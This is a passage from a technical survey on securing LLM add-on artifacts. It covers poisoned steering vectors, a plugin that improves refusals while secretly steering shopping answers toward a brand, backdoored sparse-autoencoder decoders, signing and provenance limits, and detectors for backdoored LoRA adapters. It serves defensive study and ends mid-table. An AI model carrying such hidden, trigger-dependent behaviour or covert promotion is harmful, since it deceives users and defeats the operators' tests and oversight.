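Removing r̂ closed between 13% and 45% of the gap here, compared with 82% for the poisoned vectors. The two tests used different requests, but the main reason for the difference is probably that the attacker aimed the poisoned vectors at exactly the direction the defence removes. The 82% figure comes from one attack, so it isn't a reliable guide to how well the defence would work on an arbitrary vector.

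CAST uses the same subtraction with a different direction, b, which it learns separately for each steering vector:

v* = v − (v·b)b

The software searches for the b whose removal best restores refusals of harmful requests, which it measures by the probability of words such as "cannot" at the start of an answer. The cleaned vector must still affect its intended trait almost as much as the original did, and it must not make the model refuse more harmless requests than it would with no vector.

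Both limits were necessary. When Li and Kasneci dropped them in one test, the attack success rate fell slightly below that of the model with no vector, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points. With the limits in place, such refusals rose by at most about 4 points, on a set of borderline questions. CAST also worked against three jailbreak methods that were not used to learn b. In the main tests, it kept the attack success rate no more than 4.6 points above that of the unsteered model. The trait stayed at full strength on two of the models but lost about a quarter of its strength in some settings on Qwen2.5-14B. Li and Kasneci did not poison any of these vectors, so how well CAST would handle a poisoned one is untested.

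### Steering libraries and a plugin with a second purpose

The software that loads steering vectors doesn't apply defences like these by itself, and it makes few checks of any kind. In *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited eight open-source steering libraries, including repeng, IBM's activation-steering and the control-vector feature of llama.cpp. None verified a digital signature or a hash, and all let a loaded file change the residual stream at any layer by any amount.

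Some of the libraries can also run code hidden in a file. The evidence is clear for steering-vectors, pyreft and vLLM-Lens. The paper's table marks all three as unsafe and lists pickle, which can execute commands when opened, as one of their formats. The evidence is uncertain for two others because the paper is inconsistent. Its text refers to four libraries based on pickle, and the table marks a fourth library, EasySteer, as unsafe, but the table lists EasySteer's formats as GGUF and JSON, and the paper doesn't explain how it would run code. The table marks rotalabs-steer as safe, although it loads PyTorch's .pt files, which normally use pickle.

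Yan and colleagues also built a malicious plugin, presented as a way to make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably. It does so, but it also steers the answer towards a chosen brand when a user asks a neutral question about what to buy. Unlike an ordinary steering vector, the plugin acts differently on the two kinds of request, so it needs software that accepts more than a single fixed vector.

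The plugin was tested on five models and six brands. The table compares each model with and without it. The brand columns are averages over the six brands, calculated from the paper's results.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, no plugin | With plugin | Answers naming the brand, no plugin | With plugin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74% | 100% | 31% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 98% | 29% | 94% |
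| Mistral-7B | 16% | 100% | 31% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 98% | 37% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92% | 96% | 36% | 77% |

The paper counts any answer that names the brand as a successful attack, but models often mention famous brands without being attacked. Nike, for example, appeared in 42% to 60% of answers to the relevant questions before the attack. The most striking change was on Llama-3.1-8B, where mentions of Mercedes rose from 9% of answers to 96%. The abstract gives 97.8% as the highest success rate, but the results table lists 100% for Nike on Llama-3.1-8B.

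A harmless version of the plugin, with only the refusal function, had exactly the same refusal rates as the malicious version on all five models. Someone who tested the malicious version on harmful requests would have seen a safety tool working as described. The paper's measures don't include refusals of harmless requests, so both versions may have achieved their scores partly by refusing too much.

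Yan and colleagues say their defence, Scrubbing, works while the model runs and cuts the attack success rate by 80%. The paper describes it only in general terms, as suppressing unusual changes to the model's activations and correcting how they develop from layer to layer. It gives no procedure and no table of results, so readers can't reproduce the defence or check the 80% figure from the paper alone.

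### Backdoors in interpretability tools

Researchers also share files that were designed for studying a model and can be used to steer it. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that rewrites the residual stream at one layer as a combination of a few "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Its encoder turns the internal vector h into a list z of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder turns the list back into an approximation of the original:

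z = E(h) and ĥ = Wz + b

A researcher can read z to see which concepts are active. To steer the model, the researcher changes some of the strengths in z and replaces h with ĥ in the computation. Aidakhmetov and colleagues mention that the company Goodfire has sold this kind of steering as a service, using SAEs it had released for two Llama models.

In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who publishes an SAE with an altered decoder. The language model and the encoder stay the same, so the SAE reports the same features as before for any given internal vector. If the attacker changes W to W′ and b to b′, the vector that goes back into the model changes by

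(W′ − W)z + (b′ − b)

The first part is a steering vector that varies with the features present, which gives the attacker more control than a fixed vector would. The second part is an ordinary steering vector.

Ahlers and colleagues tested a harmless behaviour, in which the model's programs include an unrequested line that prints a greeting. They used 139 programming tasks, with the SAE at many different places in each of three models. The median share of programs containing the extra line was 92.4% for Gemma 3 4B, 87.8% for Qwen3 1.7B and 88.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. With the original SAEs, the median was zero.

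Making the behaviour depend on a trigger was much less reliable. A task counted as a success only if the line appeared with the trigger and not without it. The median success rate was between 9% and 14% on the three models. On Llama, the median insertion rate was 74% with the trigger and 50% without it, so an ordinary test would probably have exposed the backdoor. But the best case, on Gemma, succeeded on 98.6% of tasks and never inserted the line without the trigger.

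Standard measures of an SAE's quality often did not reveal the change. In nine SAEs that Ahlers and colleagues examined closely, the average number of active features barely changed, and the reconstruction error rose by at most 4.2%. Scores for editing features mostly stayed close to the originals. One altered SAE for Qwen, however, fell from 77% to 60% on a measure of how well the model still predicts text with the SAE in place.

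Even the original SAEs can greatly reduce a model's performance. Llama solved 67.6% of the programming tasks without an SAE and a median of 20.1% with an original one. With a backdoored one it solved 33.8%, so a user choosing between the two on this test would have picked the backdoored file. Because the losses are so large, it is unlikely that many people would run these particular SAEs in a working product. The people most exposed for now are probably researchers and developers experimenting with steering. Someone who only reads the features and never puts ĥ back into the model is safe from this attack, because the altered decoder can't affect the model's answers.

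For everyone else, Ahlers and colleagues recommend hashes, signatures and records of how an SAE was trained. They also recommend giving the model varied prompts that include details that shouldn't matter, such as formatting, and comparing its answers when it runs with the new SAE, with a trusted SAE and with no SAE. They tested none of these defences.

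## What can a signature or a provenance record prove about such a file?

A valid signature proves that whoever controls a particular key or account approved exactly these bytes. It doesn't prove that the file is safe or that anyone has tested it. A provenance record adds a claim about how somebody made the file, such as which base model and training data they used, and that claim is only as reliable as the person or system that wrote it. Both matter for non-weight artifacts such as soft prompts and adapters because nobody can read them, so operators have to rely heavily on knowing where they came from.

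### From a folder of files to a signature

The main format for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a specification that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, introduced in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one OMS signature covers a whole folder, including weights, configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The usual software for making these signatures comes from Sigstore, an open-source project that provides free signing tools. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced the first stable version of this software, built with OpenSSF, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer.

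The software first hashes every file. It can hash several at once and, according to CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition, it can also divide very large files into pieces. It then lists each file's path and hash in a manifest:

M = {(path₁, H(f₁)), (path₂, H(f₂)), …}

The signer uses a private key k to sign the manifest:

σ = Sign(k, M)

Changing any file changes its hash, so this one signature covers the whole folder. The software saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, often named model.sig. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes three layers in this file: a statement containing the hashes, an envelope that adds the signature, and an outer bundle.

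A publisher can sign with a long-lived key, but anyone who steals that key can also sign with it until someone discovers the theft. With Sigstore, the signer instead logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, and receives a certificate that ties a newly created key to that account. The certificate expires within minutes, and the software discards the key after using it.

Sigstore also records the signature in a public log that doesn't let anyone remove entries. Each entry has a timestamp, so a recipient can confirm years later that the signer used the certificate before it expired. A publisher could still sign two versions of a model and send them to different people. Both signatures would be valid and the log would contain both, but somebody would have to notice the two entries. Google (2025) therefore goes a little too far in arguing that the log ensures that every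 user gets the same model.

To verify a folder, the recipient tells the software which signer to expect. The software checks that σ is valid and belongs to that signer, then hashes the files on disk to make a new manifest, M′. It accepts the folder only if M′ = M. IBM's *Signature verification* warns users to make sure first that they have not added, removed or modified any files.

Verifying a signature protects the recipient only if they name the right signer. Sigstore's *model_signing* documentation gives defaults for signing but says that verification has no sensible defaults. An attacker can sign a poisoned adapter from their own account, and verification will succeed for a recipient who copies the expected identity from the attacker's page. An attacker could also supply a false certificate. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells users to download NVIDIA's certificate from the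 same service that provides the models, so someone who took over that service could replace both. A copy of the certificate obtained earlier or from another source is safer.

A signer can also leave files out of the signature. One example in Sigstore's documentation excludes README.md, which on Hugging Face is the model card. If a publisher did this with an adapter, someone with access to the repository could change the card's advice about which base model or strength to use without invalidating the signature.

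### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue, since March 2025. IBM signs all its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, and Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) reports that Cohere signs all its Command models there too.

Google tried a more automatic approach on its hub, Kaggle. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which authors upload models as usual and the hub signs each one with the uploader's account identity. In July 2026, Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's working group on AI, said on the OpenSSF podcast *What’s in the SOSS?* (2026) that Kaggle's upload software generates the signatures and its servers verify them. He added that the project still needed more hubs and model-loading libraries to adopt it.

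Hugging Face hosts signed models but doesn't appear to check OMS signatures itself. Its guide *Signing commits with GPG* describes a separate feature that lets authors sign commits, which are recorded changes to a repository. According to Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights*, a "Verified" badge means the signature on a commit matches a key in the author's profile. The badge shows who made the change but doesn't mean anyone examined the file.

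Some adapters already have signatures. Each LoRA adapter in IBM's *granitelib-core-r1.0* collection has its own signature, which covers every file in that adapter's folder. These signatures don't cover the base model, because it is in another repository.

Other non-weight artifacts need no special signing format. Maruseac notes that OMS treats a model as a collection of files, so the same library can sign almost anything. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* applies OMS to folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents. A publisher could sign a soft prompt, a trained KV cache or a steering vector in the same way, but no major publisher seems to do so yet.

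Publishers have been quicker to sign files than operators have been to check them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that enforcement on the serving side is still manual. The closest it finds to an automatic check is an add-on for Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. The add-on makes a server verify a model's signature before it starts, and Red Hat includes it in a product. NVIDIA's serving software automatically compares checksums of the files it downloads, but users have to run a series of commands to verify the signature. OpenSSF still lists model signing in its "Sandbox", the stage for young projects, and IBM calls the feature experimental.

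### Records of how someone made a file

CoSAI divides signed claims into three kinds. An integrity claim gives a file's hash. A provenance claim adds the process and inputs that produced the file, and a property claim reports something else about it, such as a test score. The signature ties each claim to the party that made the claim.

The in-toto format gives all these claims the same structure, with a subject (a file's name and hash) and a predicate (the claim itself). OMS uses this format for its manifest.

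SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of guidelines for protecting software as it goes from source code to finished product. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), its provenance record lists the system that built the software, the instructions and settings that system used, and the hashes of the dependencies. For an adapter, the builder would be a training service, the settings would include the rank, and the dependencies would be the base model and the training data.

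How much a provenance record proves depends on who writes it. At SLSA's lowest level, publishers can write their own, so an attacker who trains an adapter at home can claim anything about how it was made. At higher levels, a hosted service produces and signs the record, and the customer's code can't reach the signing key. This makes the record much harder to falsify, but an attacker can still give an uncompromised training service poisoned data and receive an accurate record of the training.

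A stronger check for ordinary software is to recompile the source code and see whether the bytes match. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, report that more than 96% of Debian Linux's packages pass this test. They also examined 198 of the most popular repositories of compressed GGUF models, and none recorded everything needed to reproduce its files exactly. When they supplied settings that four of the publishers had left out, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit, so the main obstacle was missing information.

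Training an adapter is usually harder to repeat exactly than compressing a model, because tiny rounding differences on graphics processors can grow over thousands of training steps. Steering vectors made from example texts are easier to reproduce, but the poisoned vectors of Aidakhmetov and colleagues passed a check that recomputed them.

Provenance for models is also at an early stage. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) reports that a new group is working out how to apply SLSA to machine learning, where development chains tend to be longer. A draft format, SLSA's *Dependency Provenance*, might be useful sooner. It records who brought an outside file into an organisation, which system they used and where the file came from. An operator could create such a record even for an adapter whose author provided nothing.

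In the GitHub discussion *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean argues that a model's signature shouldn't cover its other records, because adding a new security scan could then invalidate the signature. But if the signature doesn't cover those records, someone redistributing the model can delete an unflattering one and the signature stays valid. ralphbean proposes that recipients require particular records from particular signers and reject the model if one is missing.

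### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* describes the AI version as a standard, auditable record of a model's datasets, weights and methods. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX.

CycloneDX 1.6 (2024) has a component type for machine-learning models, with fields for hashes, datasets and the models they derive from. SPDX 3.0 (2024) has an AI package type with fields for training information and settings, and it can link a model to its training data or to a model it derives from. A publisher can use either format to list an adapter as a model that depends on a base model with a particular hash.

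Neither version has a category for soft prompts, prefixes, KV caches or steering vectors. A publisher could list one as a model, as data or as an ordinary file, and explain the rest in free text or custom fields. Two publishers might therefore describe the same kind of artifact differently, and an automatic rule written for one description would miss the other. There is also no standard field for the strength at which to run an adapter or steering vector.

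Operators can enforce rules based on a bill of materials. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a Kubernetes cluster that refused a model because its bill of materials listed an unacceptable licence, even though its signature was valid. But such a rule depends on the publisher filling in the bill honestly, and a publisher who planted a backdoor won't list it.

### A signed adapter bundle

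Suppose a company publishes an adapter that turns English questions into database queries, and tests it at 80% strength on one base model. It puts four files in a folder and signs the folder with OMS:

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| Adapter | The trained matrices |
| Adapter configuration | Rank, α, the matrices to modify and the base model's name |
| Run settings | Strength: 0.8 |
| Required files | SHA-256 hashes of the base model, tokenizer and chat template |

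The first three files are complete, but the fourth contains only hashes of files stored elsewhere. OMS verification confirms that nobody has altered this list, but it doesn't check the base model on the operator's disk against it. The operator's loading software has to do that separately.

| What goes wrong | Does OMS verification catch it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the adapter | Yes | A check of the copy the server will load |
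| Someone changes the strength | Only if they edit a signed file | A server that takes the strength only from the signed file |
| Someone swaps the base model | No | A comparison with the signed list of hashes |
| Someone steals the publisher's account | Only if the thief can't sign | A signing identity separate from the hub account |
| The publisher trains on poisoned data | No | Evidence about the data or the adapter's behaviour |

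If an attacker swaps the adapter for a different file, the new file's hash doesn't match the manifest, so verification fails even if the attacker controls the hub. The operator needs to check the file just before loading it, as CoSAI recommends, and again whenever a running server replaces the adapter. An attacker can still substitute an older version with a flaw that the publisher has since fixed, because the publisher's signature on that version is still valid. An operator can prevent this by recording the hash of the approved version and accepting no other.

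The scaling factor α, which sets a LoRA adapter's strength, is in the signed configuration file, so changing it breaks the signature. But many programs also accept a separate multiplier when they load an adapter, and changing that doesn't alter the signed files. To prevent this, the server has to read the strength from the signed settings and refuse any other value. *Customization under Fire* found that a backdoor that is almost inactive at half strength can work at full strength, so a clean test result at one strength is weak evidence that the adapter is safe at another.

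The configuration identifies the base model only by name, so an altered copy with the same name can replace it. The signed list of hashes reveals the substitution if the loading software checks the files against it. The same check detects a changed tokenizer or chat template. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) found that publishers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, which leaves templates open to change. It concludes that signing the entire release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack it studies.

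This comparison will also reject harmless copies. A compressed version of the right base model has a different hash, and Liu and Tsai's results suggest that an operator will rarely be able to prove that it came from the original. The publisher can list the hash of each compressed version on which it has tested the adapter. A version missing from the list may be harmless, but the publisher hasn't tested the adapter on it.

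A signature protects against a stolen hub account only if the thief can't use the account to sign files. If the publisher signs with a key on a separate hardware device, someone with only the hub password can upload a poisoned adapter but can't sign it, and an operator who requires the publisher's signature will reject it. If the hub automatically signs uploads with the uploader's identity, as in the Kaggle prototype, the poisoned adapter gets a valid signature. Hugging Face's "Verified" badge has a similar weakness, since a thief could probably add their own key to the stolen profile. Hugging Face now makes accounts harder to steal by supporting passkeys, which let people log in with a fingerprint or security key instead of a password.

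Sigstore's log can help a publisher detect misuse of a stolen signing identity. *model-signing 1.1.1*, the signing library's release page, advises signers to monitor the log for their own identity. A publisher who sees an unfamiliar signature can warn users, but servers may have loaded the adapter by then. A signature made with an ordinary private key does not have to appear in the log.

If event-stream's users had required the original author's personal signature, the first release by the volunteer who took over would have failed verification, alerting them to the new maintainer. A signature in the project's name would not have revealed the change.

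An honest publisher can unknowingly train an adapter on data poisoned to plant a backdoor, record the process accurately and sign the result. Every hash will match, because nobody has altered anything since the publisher approved it. The operator could reject the adapter only by knowing that the data was bad or by detecting the backdoor.

A provenance record becomes useful once somebody discovers the poisoning. Suppose an operator runs 200 adapters and six of them used the poisoned dataset. Complete records let the operator find and remove those six immediately, instead of investigating all 200 or continuing to run some that may be harmful. Maruseac describes using GUAC, an OpenSSF program that collects such records, to find every model trained on a dataset that needs withdrawing. The records have to include the dataset's hash, because its name alone doesn't show whether a publisher used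 the poisoned version.

### Valid signatures on files never used together

An operator might load this adapter together with one from another publisher. Both signatures can be valid, and both publishers can have tested their work carefully, even if no one has run the two adapters together. Verifying each folder does not establish that the combination is safe, and an attacker may have designed components that produce a backdoor only after they are merged.

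Files can also fail in combination when none of them is malicious. Hardalov and colleagues tested separately trained KV caches that worked well alone but badly together, and each could have had a valid signature.

If the operator merges the adapters into a new file, neither publisher's signature applies to it. CoSAI thinks anyone who derives a new model becomes a producer and should sign the result. The operator can create a new manifest that lists the adapters' order, their strengths and the hashes of all the files, test the running combination, and sign a property claim with the results. Changing one adapter or its strength would then require a new test and a new signature.

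The formats don't yet make this routine. OpenSSF is still discussing how to represent a model's lineage, and Maruseac says the next major version of OMS should hold several kinds of claim in one file, including that one model is a compressed version of another. For now, an operator can sign an ordinary file that describes the combination, but other people's software won't be able to interpret it.

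### Foundation or false assurance?

Supporters call signing a foundation for other defences. CoSAI argues that it lets organisations filter models by claims from people they trust, and NVIDIA calls it a first step from implicit to explicit trust. This view has a good technical basis, because a test result is useful only if the operator knows which file was tested. The report has to identify that file by its hash, and unless a signature or some other trusted channel protects the report, an attacker can replace the hash along with the file.

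Critics worry that people will take a valid signature as a sign of safety. Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest publisher can validly sign a backdoored file. CoSAI itself says that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It also says that signing completely eliminates the risk of a distributor altering a model, but this is true only if recipients verify the signature and learn the signer's expected identity from a source the distributor doesn't control.

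The supporters' case is strongest for a swapped adapter, because the signature provides almost all the protection needed. The critics are clearly right about poisoned data, where a signature can make a harmful adapter look more trustworthy without making it any safer. For changed strengths and swapped base models, the answer depends on what the publisher signed. A signature on the full bundle can catch both, but one on the adapter's folder alone, like IBM's, can't detect a different base model. After an account theft, the supporters have the better case if the signing key is separate from the account, and the critics do if the hub signs automatically.

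The two views are compatible because a signature can be necessary for several checks without being enough for any of them. The practical disagreement is about whether a "Signed" badge makes people skip the other checks, and nobody seems to have measured this.

A stranger's signature is weak evidence that a file is safe, because an attacker can sign a file as easily as an honest publisher can. A signature is better evidence if it identifies a person or company with a record of careful work and something to lose. Most adapters on public hubs come from people the operator knows nothing about, so the operator would still have to examine the file itself.

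## Can a scanner find a backdoor in such a file?

Scanners on public hubs can find many files that run malicious code, but they aren't designed to find a backdoor in an adapter's weights. Researchers have built detectors for backdoored LoRA adapters, and several got perfect or nearly perfect scores on adapters from the same laboratory. When the base model, the type of attack or the adapter's rank changed, some of those scores were no better than guessing.

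### What hub scanners look for

Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists malware scanning, pickle scanning, secrets scanning and scanners from two security companies, JFrog and Protect AI. VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files for malware, announced in October 2025 that its results also appear beside files on the hub.

Hugging Face's malware scanner checks every file whenever an author changes a repository, according to *Malware Scanning*. A file without a badge may still be waiting to be scanned, or its scan may have failed, so a file with no warning hasn't necessarily passed. Pickle files can call functions when opened, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a list of everything such a file would import. Secrets scanning looks for passwords and keys that authors uploaded by mistake.

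Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that JFrog's scanner reads any code it finds in a model file and tries to work out what the code does, because such code is often harmless. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* describes similar checks, which trace the paths that code in a pickle file could take. However, JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that some models marked "Dangerous" on Hugging Face are harmless and that some malicious models are not marked.

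Chat templates are programs too, but the hub's scans missed poisoned ones both when Fogel and colleagues uploaded them as a test and in the attacks of November 2026. Düzgün offers a separate tool, GGUF Radar, which detects altered GGUF files and rebuilds clean ones.

None of these checks tests the behaviour a file was trained to produce. A clean adapter and a backdoored one can have the same header, file size and matrix shapes and differ only in the matrix values, so the checks give the same result for both.

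### Training a classifier on adapters

A static scan for backdoors has to examine the values in the file. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024; presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025) trained a neural network to tell backdoored adapters from clean ones.

PEFTGuard multiplies each pair of adapter matrices to get the full update, ΔW = BA, which has the same shape whatever the adapter's rank. It then stacks the updates to the query and value matrices of every layer. For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, this makes 64 matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, more than a billion in total. A convolutional layer condenses these numbers by applying the same small filters across the stack, and an MLP uses the result to classify the adapter as backdoored or clean. The defender doesn't need to run the language model or know the trigger.

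Sun and colleagues made 13,300 adapters to train and test PEFTGuard, a backdoor detector. On Llama-2-7B, it classified between 98.3% and 100% of the test adapters correctly, depending on the task and attack. In one experiment, it reached 97% accuracy after training on only 100 adapters.

Accuracy depends on where the defender sets the threshold between "clean" and "backdoored". Researchers therefore also report the AUC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms at every threshold. If s is the detector's score,

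AUC = P(s of a random backdoored adapter > s of a random clean one)

with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means that every backdoored adapter scores higher than every clean one, and 0.5 is what random scores would give.

Sun and colleagues also tried the detector on adapters unlike those it had learned from:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | DoRA, a close variant | 99.3% | 1.000 |
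| LoRA | AdaLoRA, which varies the rank | 50.0% | 0.000 |
| Rank 256 | Rank 2,048 | 96.0% | 0.995 |
| Sentence-structure triggers | Writing-style triggers | 95.3% | 0.986 |
| Fixed-sentence triggers | Writing-style triggers | 64.3% | 0.965 |
| Rare-word triggers | Writing-style triggers | 50.0% | 0.662 |

The AUC of 0.000 means that every backdoored AdaLoRA adapter scored lower than every clean one, so the detector separated the two groups perfectly but in the wrong order. An operator would need some AdaLoRA adapters already labelled as clean or backdoored to know that the scores should be reversed. In the fifth row, the order is nearly right but the threshold is in the wrong place, and correcting it would also take labelled examples.

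Training on three of the four attack types together, with a different training method and a combination of three classifiers, raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%. However, all four types came from the same laboratory and used the same news-classification data. A base model with matrices of a different size also needs a new classifier. Published attacks have evaded a static detector, though often with a weaker backdoor or a less useful adapter.

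### Twenty statistics from one layer

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) replaced the billion numbers with 20. They expected a simple link between a trigger and a planted answer to concentrate an adapter's update in a few directions.

Their detector examines the updates to four attention matrices in one layer: query, key, value and output. As in Dong and colleagues' scan, it splits each update into simple parts whose sizes are the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ. With πⱼ = σⱼ/Σσ for each part's share of the total, it computes five statistics for each matrix:

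- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the Frobenius norm, √(Σσⱼ²), which measures the overall size of the update
- the concentration, E = σ₁/Σσⱼ
- the entropy, H = −Σπⱼ log πⱼ, which is high when the parts are of similar size
- the kurtosis of the entries in ΔW, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

Suppose one update has singular values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and another has 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Both sets add up to 10. The first, more even update has a concentration of 0.4 and an entropy of 1.28, using natural logarithms. The second has a concentration of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.71.

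Finding the singular values takes little computation because the detector doesn't have to work on the full matrix. It factors B as Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ as Q₂R₂, where the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. The matrix M = R₁R₂ᵀ then has the same non-zero singular values as BA. At rank 16, M is 16 × 16. The detector still reconstructs ΔW to compute the kurtosis.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues rescale the 20 statistics to a common scale, and logistic regression combines them into a score between 0 and 1:

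s = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·φ + b)))

where φ is the list of rescaled statistics, and w and b are learned from labelled adapters. If the clean and backdoored adapters in a validation set don't overlap, the threshold goes a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest backdoored one.

Researchers trained separate detectors for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters per model. Each detector correctly classified 50 new clean adapters and 50 new backdoored ones.

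No single statistic could have done this across all three models. Concentration was the most useful for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma. The largest singular value was among the weakest, with an average AUC of 0.62 to 0.65, which fits Dong and colleagues' failure to detect backdoors with it. Each model needed its own detector because the adapters differed more by base model than by whether they had a backdoor.

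For Llama adapters, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues listed the 20 tokens that the strongest direction in each update favoured most. The planted word ranked about fifth on average in the most heavily poisoned adapters, but was usually absent from the list in the most lightly poisoned ones. A defender might therefore learn what a strong backdoor does before running the model, but a list without suspicious words wouldn't show that the adapter is safe.

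### Testing the model's answers

A behavioural test runs the model with the adapter loaded and examines its answers. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested this method on adapters that classify messages as attacks on a chatbot or harmless requests. A backdoored adapter labels an attack as harmless when the message begins with the trigger.

The tester doesn't know the trigger, so the test tries a list of opening phrases. It puts each phrase p in front of a set of known attacks and records rₚ, the share that the adapter then labels as harmless. With m phrases, it computes two scores:

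mean = (1/m) Σ rₚ

gap = (largest rₚ) − mean

The mean and the gap should both be close to zero for a clean adapter. If one phrase out of 20 works 60% of the time and the others never work, the mean is 0.03 and the gap is 0.57. A backdoor that responds to many phrases raises the mean as well.

Lelle set the thresholds using 34 adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4 clean and 30 backdoored. Both scores had an AUC of 1.00 when the list included phrases similar to the trigger, even if it didn't include the trigger itself. After Lelle removed all the similar phrases, the AUC fell to between 0.91 and 0.93. Thresholds that flagged none of the four clean adapters then caught 25 or 26 of the 30 backdoored ones. The missed adapters all had fairly weak backdoors.

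Another trigger, a longer phrase made mostly of common words, was harder to find. When nothing on the list resembled it, three backdoored adapters had gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, and a clean one had a gap of 0.029. The mean was more useful, but it clearly flagged only two of the three backdoored adapters.

Choosing better phrases is difficult because different models can learn different things from the same trigger. Trained on the same poisoned data, Lelle's Qwen adapters reacted mainly to a rare term in the trigger, while the Llama-3.2-1B adapters reacted to the trigger's ordinary first word. A list that covers one model's likely triggers can therefore miss a backdoor in another.

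The thresholds worked on two other models without adjustment, correctly classifying all seven adapters in a test on Qwen2.5-7B and all four in a test on Llama-3.2-1B. But each test had only one clean adapter, so the results are much better evidence about detections than about false alarms. In a later test on the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a longer list of phrases, a clean adapter had a gap of 0.031, which would have raised a false alarm at the original threshold of 0.025.

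Lelle's task was also unusually easy to score because it had only two possible labels, so the tester knew exactly which mistake to look for. Someone testing an adapter for programming or medical advice has to decide what a harmful answer looks like and then recognise it among thousands of ordinary ones.

### A weight statistic that failed on a larger model

Lelle tested a static scan on the same adapters. For each of the 196 matrices that an adapter modifies, the scan divides the Frobenius norm of the update by the square root of the number of entries:

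n = ‖BA‖ / √(rows × columns)

The adapter's score is the standard deviation of n across the 196 matrices. An ordinary processor can compute it in under a second. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this score had an AUC of 1.00 and caught every adapter that the phrase test had missed.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC was 0.65. Lelle compared 4 clean and 19 backdoored adapters there and traced the failure to the random numbers that start the training:

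| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average change from poisoned training (millionths) | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters (millionths) | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

On the smaller model, the backdoor changed the score by about four times the ordinary variation between clean adapters. On the larger one, the change was only a quarter of that variation, so the starting numbers affected the score more than the backdoor did. The best of the 19 weight statistics that Lelle tried had an AUC of 0.70 on the larger model. At a threshold with no false alarms, it flagged 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters.

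Changing the rank caused trouble even on the original model, because higher-rank adapters have higher scores. Lelle applied the threshold for rank 16 to other ranks:

| Rank | Clean adapters flagged | Backdoored adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 0 of 4 | 30 of 30 |
| 32 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

A defender can fix this problem fairly simply by setting a separate threshold for each rank, since the adapter's configuration file lists its rank. Within each rank, the score still separated the clean adapters from the backdoored ones.

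On Llama-3.2-1B, the standard deviation of n had an AUC of 0.56, but the average of n had an AUC of 1.00. The second result is weak evidence, because Lelle compared only three clean adapters with three backdoored ones and looked at many statistics. A meaningless statistic would separate two groups of three perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten.

The weight score also doesn't seem to measure the backdoor itself. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was high even for adapters whose poisoned training had failed to produce a working backdoor. The behavioural test classified such an adapter as clean. A defender may still want to know that somebody tried to poison an adapter, but the weight score doesn't show whether they succeeded.

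### Monitoring the adapter while it runs

When a detector flags a whole adapter, the operator can discard it or try to repair it, which sometimes works. Sun and colleagues took a backdoored adapter for classifying film reviews, mixed its weights with those of the original model and trained the result on clean data. This cut the attack success rate from 100% to 7.2% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

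Obidov and colleagues instead keep the adapter and reject individual requests. Their method, LoRAScan, monitors the adapter's A matrices, each of which reduces the model's internal vector to r numbers. They found that a trigger tends to produce very large values at a few tokens, while an ordinary request produces more even values across tokens.

Let aₜ be the size of A's output at token t, M the largest aₜ in the prompt and ā the average. At each place where the adapter attaches to the model, the spike score is

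s = M log(1 + M/ā)

The score rises both with the size of the largest value and with how far it stands out. For a prompt of ten tokens, with natural logarithms:

| Values of a | M | ā | Spike score |
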